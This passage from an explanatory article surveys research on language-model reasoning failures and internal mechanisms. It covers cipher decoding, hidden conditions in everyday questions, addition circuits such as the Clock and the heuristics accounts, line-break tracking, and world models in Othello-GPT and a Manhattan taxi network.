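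The main experiment used three sets of 100 sentences. The likely sentences came from a news site, for example "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The less likely ones were the same sentences with some words replaced by grammatical but improbable ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). The very unlikely ones were these altered sentences with all but the first and last words shuffled. When the sentences were encoded with a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly but only 13% of the very unlikely ones. Someone who decodes letter by letter would follow the same steps for both.

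The size of the shift mattered even more. On likely sentences, GPT-4 was right 82% of the time with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% with each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 appear in text far more often than the rest because 1 is the obvious example for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

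When the shift was 10, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous quotations unrelated to the coded message. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The formula predicts this kind of error for a cipher that the model has barely learned, because the input hardly favours one output over another and the model therefore produces common text.

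The same pattern appeared in other pairs of tasks that follow almost identical procedures.

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rare task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
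| Translate into Pig Latin | 39% | Translate into an invented variant of Pig Latin | 13% |

Reverse order is probably not inherently harder than normal order. People mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%). Other evidence that frequency matters is less clear. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers had to estimate frequencies from public collections of web text. In the collection they used for ciphers, 13 is by far the most common shift, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3.

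GPT-4 answered these questions without extended written reasoning, and the researchers claimed only that rare cases are harder, not impossible. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tasks to o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the messages in the most likely group and 47% in the least likely. It was about as accurate on the hardest messages as GPT-4 had been on easy ones, but likelihood still affected its accuracy. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, which suggests those cases were harder for it.

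With o1-preview, the effect of a task being rare almost disappeared. It joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. Some of the gap between common and rare tasks came back when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking the model to sort words that all began with "i". Both models are now old, and later ones may well have narrowed the gap further. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem by writing a short program to decode a cipher.

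### Letters, decimals and unrelated associations

Chat assistants became notorious in 2024 for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that a language model receives tokens rather than letters. A word such as "berry" may be a single token, in which case the input doesn't show that it contains two r's, and the model must have learned the spelling from other text.

Tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because models do learn to spell. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, both got more than 99% right. But a model spells a word one letter at a time, with at least one forward pass for each letter, whereas a model that answers "two" straight away has to retrieve the spelling, find the matching letters and add them up before it writes anything. Counting is a separate source of error, as GPT-4's trouble with the number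 29 showed.

If this is right, writing the letters out first should help, because each letter then appears in the text the model reads back. The improvement in joining second letters fits this explanation, since that task also depends on letters inside tokens. The improvement does not prove the explanation, because o1-preview also differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

Sometimes a model also seems to take the question in the wrong sense. Transluce, a research organisation, studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used another language model to describe every neuron in Llama. These descriptions let a user see which kinds of neurons are active while Llama answers and switch groups of them off.

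Transluce used the tool to examine a common mistake of the time, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 or 9.9. Some of the active neurons respond to dates, such as 11 September, and others respond to Bible verses. 9.11 comes after 9.8 when both are read as dates or verse numbers. When Transluce switched these neurons off, the model gave the correct answer. This intervention is similar to the Texas swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it suggests that the associations helped cause the mistake.

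A reader who commented on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the organisation's founders, reported a similar fix for letter counting. Llama had answered zero when asked how many "rs" there are in "berry". The active neurons included groups for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. Llama correctly answered two once those groups were suppressed.

That is one person's experience with one question, and no one checked whether switching off unrelated neurons would have worked just as well. Even the decimal result comes from a single small model. Other assistants made the same mistake, possibly for other reasons, such as software version numbering, where 9.11 also comes after 9.9.

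### Irrelevant statements in mathematics problems

Unrelated associations can also come from the question itself. Suppose that in a school problem someone picks 40 apples on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, and five of them are rather small. A model that answers 85 when asked for the total has wrongly subtracted the small apples. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models on problems of this kind. The researchers turned school problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers or add an irrelevant statement while keeping the solution method the same. Accuracy fell, which they took as evidence that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

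The models in that study are now out of date, and school problems are no longer a difficult test. Štefánik and colleagues are therefore applying the method to olympiad problems and have published some early examples. On one problem, the score of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 60% to 20% when they inserted a plausible but irrelevant statement. Renaming the variables also lowered it to 20%, and a few harmless typing errors lowered it to 30%. On a different problem, typing errors lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30%. GPT-5.2's score on the triangle problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording that kept the meaning.

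These examples show that small changes can still disrupt recent models on hard mathematics. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked them to illustrate the drops. A model that solves the original problem only 60% of the time was already unreliable before the change. The researchers plan to exclude such cases from the final benchmark, which would probably rule out two of these three problems.

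Tests with irrelevant statements have another weakness, because the numbers in a school problem are normally there for a reason and pupils learn to use all of them. A model that subtracts the small apples may have wrongly inferred that the writer wanted them left out, which is a mistake about the writer's meaning rather than about arithmetic. Judging how strange that mistake is would require giving the altered problems to people as well. Failures caused by renamed variables or typing errors are better evidence of brittleness because those changes give the model nothing new to interpret.

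If the added statement is never relevant, a model could get full marks by ignoring every side remark, even if it would also ignore remarks that matter. A careful test would need matching problems in which the added statement does change the answer. Li and colleagues used this kind of design to study a question that spread across social media in February 2026.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

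A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four assistants in the original post recommended walking. In Wunderlich's informal follow-up, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, only five models gave the right answer consistently.

A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car has to be at the car wash, or only because it tends to recommend driving. Li and colleagues distinguish the two by changing the purpose of the trip. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is the better choice, and a model that still recommends driving did not take the purpose into account.

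They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions of this kind. In each pair, a tiny edit removes a hidden condition and reverses the sensible answer. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces something too heavy to carry with something a person can pick up. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear answer. They then asked ten models, as they stood in July 2026, every question seven times each. The table shows how often some of the models chose the option the hidden condition requires.

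| | Condition applies (higher is better) | Condition removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The best models hardly ever missed a hidden condition, but all of them sometimes applied one that was no longer there. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the original questions alone but fourth when the researchers scored the pairs. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose which questions to keep based on agreement among the same people.

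Despite the high averages, the models did worse on questions like the original one. When an object had to be at the destination, as the car did, the ten models together chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of hidden condition. On the question about new tyres, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Models released since July may do better, and some may have learned the answer to the original car wash question from the many discussions of it.

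To see how the distance influences the answer, Li and colleagues examined seven open models, for which they could read off the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive". They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. For each distance *d* they calculated a score *s*(*d*), the log probability of "walk" minus that of "drive". A model that treated the car as essential should have had a negative score for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the scores followed roughly

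*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + *δ*

where *δ* is a negative number that stays about the same at all distances. The need for the car therefore counted as one consideration to weigh against the short walk. In six of the seven models it was too weak to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, always recommended driving to the car wash, but it had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. Its correct answer came from the same kind of weighing with a different starting point. These curves describe how the answers change with the question, and the researchers do not claim to know what computation produces them.

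Prompts that make the model state its goal first can help with the car wash question. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times and got no correct answers. When instructed to set out the situation and the task before recommending an action, the model was right 85% of the time. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with the same instructions, but its score fell to between 0% and 30% when the instructions were part of a longer prompt like those in commercial products.

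Such prompts hardly helped on the paired questions. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations brought a reliable improvement, which was small. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first mostly made it find conditions that did not apply. It made the same mistake as a grader. When its instructions mentioned the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on questions from which that condition had been removed.

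Models can also point out the problem with a request and go ahead anyway. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that make no practical sense, such as planning to carry water with a slotted spoon. Each request included numbers that could be used in a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it identified the problem and declined to go along in only 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1, an open model from China, pointed out the problem but went ahead anyway in 44% of cases. The researchers rewrote the requests until a strong model failed on them and kept only those, so these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

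Wu and colleagues took cases in which a model had pointed out a problem with a request but complied anyway, and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. The models could often state it. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. That is plausible for these cases, though it isn't very surprising that a model can state something it has already pointed out. The result is weaker evidence about cases in which a model never mentioned the problem.

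The way people write may help explain why an olympiad problem can be easier for a model than a question about a trip to the car wash. Someone who sets a mathematics problem has to state every condition, and published solutions go through the steps one by one. But before February 2026, hardly anyone had a reason to write down that washing a car requires bringing the car. Mathematics is also well suited to reinforcement learning.

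## How does a language model add two numbers?

Two-digit addition is one of the few tasks that several research teams have traced from question to answer inside a language model. In these studies the model answers immediately, without writing out the columns as a schoolchild would, so it has to compute the sum in a single forward pass.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths, although its explanation to users describes carrying the 1. One path uses approximate values. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.

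The other path handles only the last digits. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This second feature works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model needs both paths to reach 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the rough estimate of 92. The estimate can be off by as much as 4 and the answer will still be right. This also explains how the model can add without carrying. Column addition works out each column separately, so the 1 has to be carried from the ones to the tens. The rough path estimates the whole sum, so its result already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

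A single feature cannot recognise only the sums ending in 5 in one step from the two digits, because it becomes active whenever its inputs add up to more than some threshold. Suppose a feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs from each pair exceed the threshold, so all four together exceed twice the threshold. The same four inputs also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those pairs must exceed the threshold too, although neither adds up to 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the table entries for particular pairs of digits can provide.

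To test the paths, the researchers suppressed features in the original model. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The rough size stayed about the same, but the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should produce 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91, so the exact wrong answers are hard to predict. There was better evidence that the paths are separate, because disturbing the last-digit features left the estimate mostly intact, and disturbing the rough-size features didn't change the last digit.

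The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written-out sum. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The model also seems to store the founding date in two parts, since one feature responds to journals founded around 1960 and another to journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

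A table of astronomical measurements activated the same feature. One observation period started at minute 6, and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognises that a table or a reference requires addition, or how it picks the numbers to add.

A sum can also be one step in a longer calculation. When the model completes (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9. But because the context shows that a multiplication follows, these features also activate others that use 9 as an intermediate result, and the model correctly answers 27.

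### Numbers as angles

Labelling features by what activates them does not explain how a model stores a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from that question in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They gave three open models, all small by current standards, the 10,000 possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

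The researchers recorded GPT-J's internal activity for every number from 0 to 360 and looked for patterns that repeat at regular intervals. They found strong patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Part of the activity also grew steadily with the size of the number. Something that goes round in a circle while steadily rising traces a helix, like a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the activity for a number *a* as

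helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*₁), sin(2π*a*/*T*₁), …, cos(2π*a*/*T*₄), sin(2π*a*/*T*₄)]

where the four periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included 100 because its pattern was also strong and because it suits a decimal number system. The list in brackets has nine entries, and *C* is a matrix, fitted to the data, that converts them into the model's much longer list of numbers.

For each period, the cosine and sine together give a point on a circle, and therefore an angle. With a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. The actual numbers, 36 and 59, are at the same positions as 6 and 9 because every ten adds a full turn. The other periods work the same way.

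| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, without full turns | What it means for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 195 |

The shorter periods are useful even though the last row seems sufficient on its own. With a period of 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. With a period of 10, they are 36 degrees apart and much harder to confuse. The long period therefore gives the approximate size and the short ones narrow it to the exact number, much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

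This is the Clock method, so called because adding the angles is like turning the hand of a clock. A model stores cosines and sines rather than the angles themselves, so it would need a trigonometric identity such as

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

to combine two numbers.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave them a sum such as 12 + 59, replaced the activity for 12 with the fitted helix for 36, and measured how much this raised the model's score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59. Models convert these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-J, copying the complete activity of the best layer raised the score by 8.34 on average, and the nine-part helix raised it by 7.21. A standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. Removing the helix did about as much damage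 as removing the layer's entire activity for that number. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just anything.

The helix was less successful on tasks other than addition. It did better than the statistical summary on subtraction but worse on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models' representation of numbers must contain something the helix does not capture.

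Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J gets from two helices to one. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for both numbers to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce activity that fits the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The team could not isolate the step in which the two helices become one, so the model's use of the trigonometric identity remains a hypothesis. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect on the answer. The researchers think Llama probably uses a modified method.

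GPT-J may use several circles with different periods because they offer some protection against small errors. Storing numbers along a straight line and adding the lengths would seem simpler, but a tiny deviation from the line is enough to reach the wrong whole number. The team fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations, and the fit was almost perfect (an *R*² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect). But when they added numbers along this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%.

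GPT-J's method of adding may also explain its mistakes. When it answered with a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A likelier explanation than a forgotten carry is that the final layers raise the scores of numbers at intervals of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. GPT-J also generally tends toward smaller answers, which would explain why more of these errors were too low. A teacher would suspect a forgotten carry if a pupil's answers were 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's answers were 10 too low no more often when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

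### Small networks and modular addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the idea of adding angles to research on much smaller networks. In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a limit *P*, just as five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In 2022 Ziming Liu and colleagues found that single-layer networks learned to solve unfamiliar modular sums when they represented numbers on a circle. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network combined the angles.

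*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a plain account of the procedure. The network places both numbers on several circles, which turn at different speeds, and adds the angles on each. It then tries out every possible answer *c* by winding each circle back by the angle for *c*. The right answer brings all the circles back to zero at once. In an idealised form, the score for *c* is

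score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*P*)

where the sum runs over the speeds *k* that the network uses. If *c* is correct, every cosine equals 1. A wrong *c* may come close to zero on one circle, but it will be well off on others.

Even a network this small can solve the problem in more than one way. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, who named the Clock in 2023, found that some networks used a different method, which they called the Pizza. It uses the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. The direction of that point gives half the combined angle, and an MLP converts this into the full angle.

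Newer experiments have confirmed that small networks can solve sums using circles alone. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular sums still solved them when researchers kept only the average of the MLP activity and five of its periodic components. The networks could not solve the sums when those five components were removed.

Models do not always develop circles, though. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when a model learns ordinary addition from scratch, the way numbers are split into tokens affects whether circles develop. If the answer takes several tokens of three digits each, the model has to compute each token as a sum that wraps around to 0 at 1,000, and it develops circles. If the answer fits into one token, several strategies work, and whether the model develops circles depends, somewhat randomly, on the procedure that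 adjusts its weights.

### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a conclusion that seems incompatible with the Clock, even though two of their four models were GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The others were Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They found that the important individual neurons followed simple rules. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. No single rule picks out 158, but the neurons' small contributions add up to give it the highest score. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics, a heuristic being a rule of thumb for a particular pattern of numbers.

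The study focused on Llama 3 8B. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each of the four basic operations. An automatic procedure counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule should apply to. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

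The rules also seem to affect the answers. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other problems. A larger drop would have been surprising, because each problem falls under several rules. When they instead switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

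The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons together supported the correct answer a little less. Having too few rules for a problem therefore does not seem to explain the errors. Some rules also have gaps: a neuron may respond to most problems with an even first number but, for no apparent reason, not to 226 − 68. A person who uses the rule that an even number minus an even number is even would be unlikely to forget it for one particular pair.

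The researchers also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training to see whether the rules had replaced an earlier method, and found no sign of one. The rules appeared gradually, and disabling them damaged the model's arithmetic at every stage tested.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The Clock and the bag of heuristics describe the same thing to some extent, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) places them on opposite sides of a long-standing debate about whether models follow algorithms or match patterns. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a heuristic, but it could also be responding to the angle for period 10. A neuron that responds to a range of numbers could be applying a threshold to a wave with a long period, which stays high over a whole stretch of numbers.

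This translation doesn't cover everything. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, some important features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, a pattern that waves don't describe well. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but regard them as only part of the mechanism. The accounts also have different implications for reliability. Adding angles should work equally well for any pair of numbers the model can represent, whereas a collection of rules can fail on unexpected pairs.

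Some of the disagreement may come from the tools. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* traces how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about a war with a plausible end date, a task for which an earlier team had already identified the main neurons. The tracing method found sensible features, but some of them favoured late years regardless of when the war began, while the neurons clearly took the starting year into account. The same computation can evidently look different depending on how researchers divide it up.

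*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how the accounts fit together. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, the model for which the evidence for the Clock had been weakest, questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier work had shown that the model represents the months in a circle, so it might find the answer by going halfway round.

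To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model output February. When they copied activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, it gave 14 or 114. Across all the month questions, copying activity into a sum produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

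The model can therefore name the wrong month even after computing the correct sum. It tends to fail on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. The same transplant showed that it had computed the correct sum, 30 in this example, in 63% of the tests on such failures, so the trouble lay in converting the sum into a month. Llama also failed at this kind of conversion when it was posed as explicit arithmetic, with sums that start again at 7, 12 or 24. Yet it correctly answered 92% of questions about weekdays and 97% of questions about hours when the offset was no longer than a full cycle.

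The sums for months, weekdays and hours all rely on the same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. These neurons form separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for one period. The periods are those of ordinary decimal arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. As Nikankin and colleagues would expect, a small number of neurons with simple patterns compute the sums. Together they add numbers on circles, as in the Clock method. At least for small sums in this model, the heuristics look like parts of a more general method.

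Other processes may also be involved. Feucht and colleagues had to make the periodic features ten times as strong as usual to change the model's answers by adjusting them, which suggests that these features do not fully control the result.

Most of this work deals with numbers of at most three digits, which these models read as single tokens. Longer numbers make carrying necessary again. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises work by Wen and colleagues on sums with as many as ten digits. In their explanation, a digit often comes out wrong by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

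A model can learn to carry explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers when the answer was written with a space before each digit. It stored the amount to carry at the position of the space. The researchers consider this compatible with the heuristics found in large models, whose training never forced them to carry systematically.

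### Keeping track of line length

Curved representations also appear when a language model decides where to break a line, a task that people hardly think of as arithmetic. The model has to continue emails, computer code and scanned articles with lines of a fixed width, but it receives only tokens and cannot see the margin as a person writing by hand can. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line.

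In one example, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and the word "tin" would bring it to 46, so the word fits. Adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. The text doesn't state the limit, so the model has to infer it from the lines above. For widths from 15 to 150 characters, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually got the breaks right by the third line.

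The model tracks its position in a line with ten main features, each active over a range of positions. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider further along the line, much as people and animals judge large quantities less precisely than small ones. The researchers compare these features to place cells, which are brain cells that become active when an animal is in a particular location.

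Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation. As with the helix, the shape seems to be a compromise. A straight line would leave neighbouring counts too close together, and giving each count its own dimension would use far too many dimensions.

A probe that assumed a straight line would not have revealed this. It predicted the character count very well, with an *R*² of 0.985, but that accuracy is little evidence of the shape in which the model stores the count.

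The model has a similar curve for the width of the line. Attention heads compare the two curves by rotating one so that it lines up with the other at a certain distance. Each head responds strongly when the room left on the line falls within a particular range, and several heads with different ranges together give a fairly precise estimate of that room. This resembles the Clock method, except that the model uses the rotation to compare two numbers rather than add them. The model then combines the remaining room with the length of the word it expects to write next. It represents these two quantities in almost independent directions, so a simple boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

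Removing the six dimensions that hold the character count had a large effect on the model's predictions only where a new line was due. Replacing the count in the 42-character example with a different one changed whether the model predicted a new line. The researchers also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that interfere with the attention heads involved and make the model misjudge its position.

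The curve may matter less for short lines than for long ones. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a later experiment in which removing a helix that represents the character count had little effect on line breaks at normal widths, but errors increased as the lines got wider. A model may have other ways to judge when a short line is full.

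## Do these systems hold a consistent picture of the world?

Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how far along a line of text it is, even though it has no view of the page. Researchers use the term "world model" for a more elaborate internal representation, one that captures the situation behind the text, such as the discs on a board or the streets of a city, and how that situation changes.

Accurate predictions alone do not show that a system has a world model. A program that had stored millions of taxi rides could give directions by finding the ride most like the current one. On ordinary trips it might do as well as a program with a street map, but it would do worse once a closed road forced the taxi onto a route that nobody had driven before. Researchers therefore either look for a world model inside the network or test the network in situations where it should fail without one. On at least one network,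 the two approaches have led to opposite conclusions.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may flip several times, so a list of moves doesn't show its current colour.

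Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Unlike Leela, the chess network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead, it never receives the board. Its 60 tokens stand for the squares where a player can place a disc, but nothing in its input shows how these squares are arranged. After one version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a version trained on a much smaller set of championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

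To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network they trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had not seen.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A small neural network used as a probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a powerful probe might be working out the board on its own instead of reading it from the network.

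Li and colleagues largely resolved that worry with an intervention. They adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the network could not have relied on memorised games. Errors on those boards averaged 0.06 with the adjustment and 2.59 without it.

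The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of as black or white. With these labels a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's activity changed its predictions as reliably as the earlier, more complicated adjustment.

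The labels look odd to someone watching the board, because a disc that stays black switches between "mine" and "yours" after every move. With these labels, the network presumably doesn't have to learn the rules twice, once for each colour. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

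### How the network works out the board

A person following an Othello game from a list of moves would set up a board and update it after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this in a single forward pass, because each update depends on the one before and, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a game can last 60 moves while the network has only eight layers.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that OthelloGPT combines many rules about small parts of the board. One rule they found applies when someone has played on A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. The network then shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may actually be "mine", and later layers then have to correct it. The team also found neurons that respond to patterns of discs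 that make a particular move legal. Individual neurons closely tracked about 90% of the 1,036 such patterns.

The team's best guess is that the network learned a bag of heuristics, but it does not rule out that the network also learned a single concise algorithm. One reader replied that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated rules if a computer performed them all at once. The heuristics for arithmetic raise much the same difficulty, since they may turn out to be parts of a more general method.

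The network also doesn't always need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, halfway through the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board representation and simpler rules.

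Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. Its top prediction is almost always legal, but choosing moves at random according to these probabilities would produce illegal ones fairly often near the end of the game.

### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, applied a harder test to transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from shortest routes with noise added, and others from random walks. The most accurate network, trained on random walks, chose legal turns 99% of the time.

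The researchers also reconstructed the street map that the network's routes implied. It contained impossible roads, and they concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

Their tests rest on the idea that, for a driver with a map, only the current intersection and the destination matter. Suppose two routes *p* and *q* end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation *x* that is possible after one is also possible after the other, so the network should satisfy

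*P*(*x* | *p*) > *ε* exactly when *P*(*x* | *q*) > *ε*

where *ε* is a small threshold, such as 0.01, above which a continuation counts as accepted. This is the compression test. A companion test, distinction, uses routes that end at different intersections, and checks whether the network accepts a continuation only after the route where it is legal.

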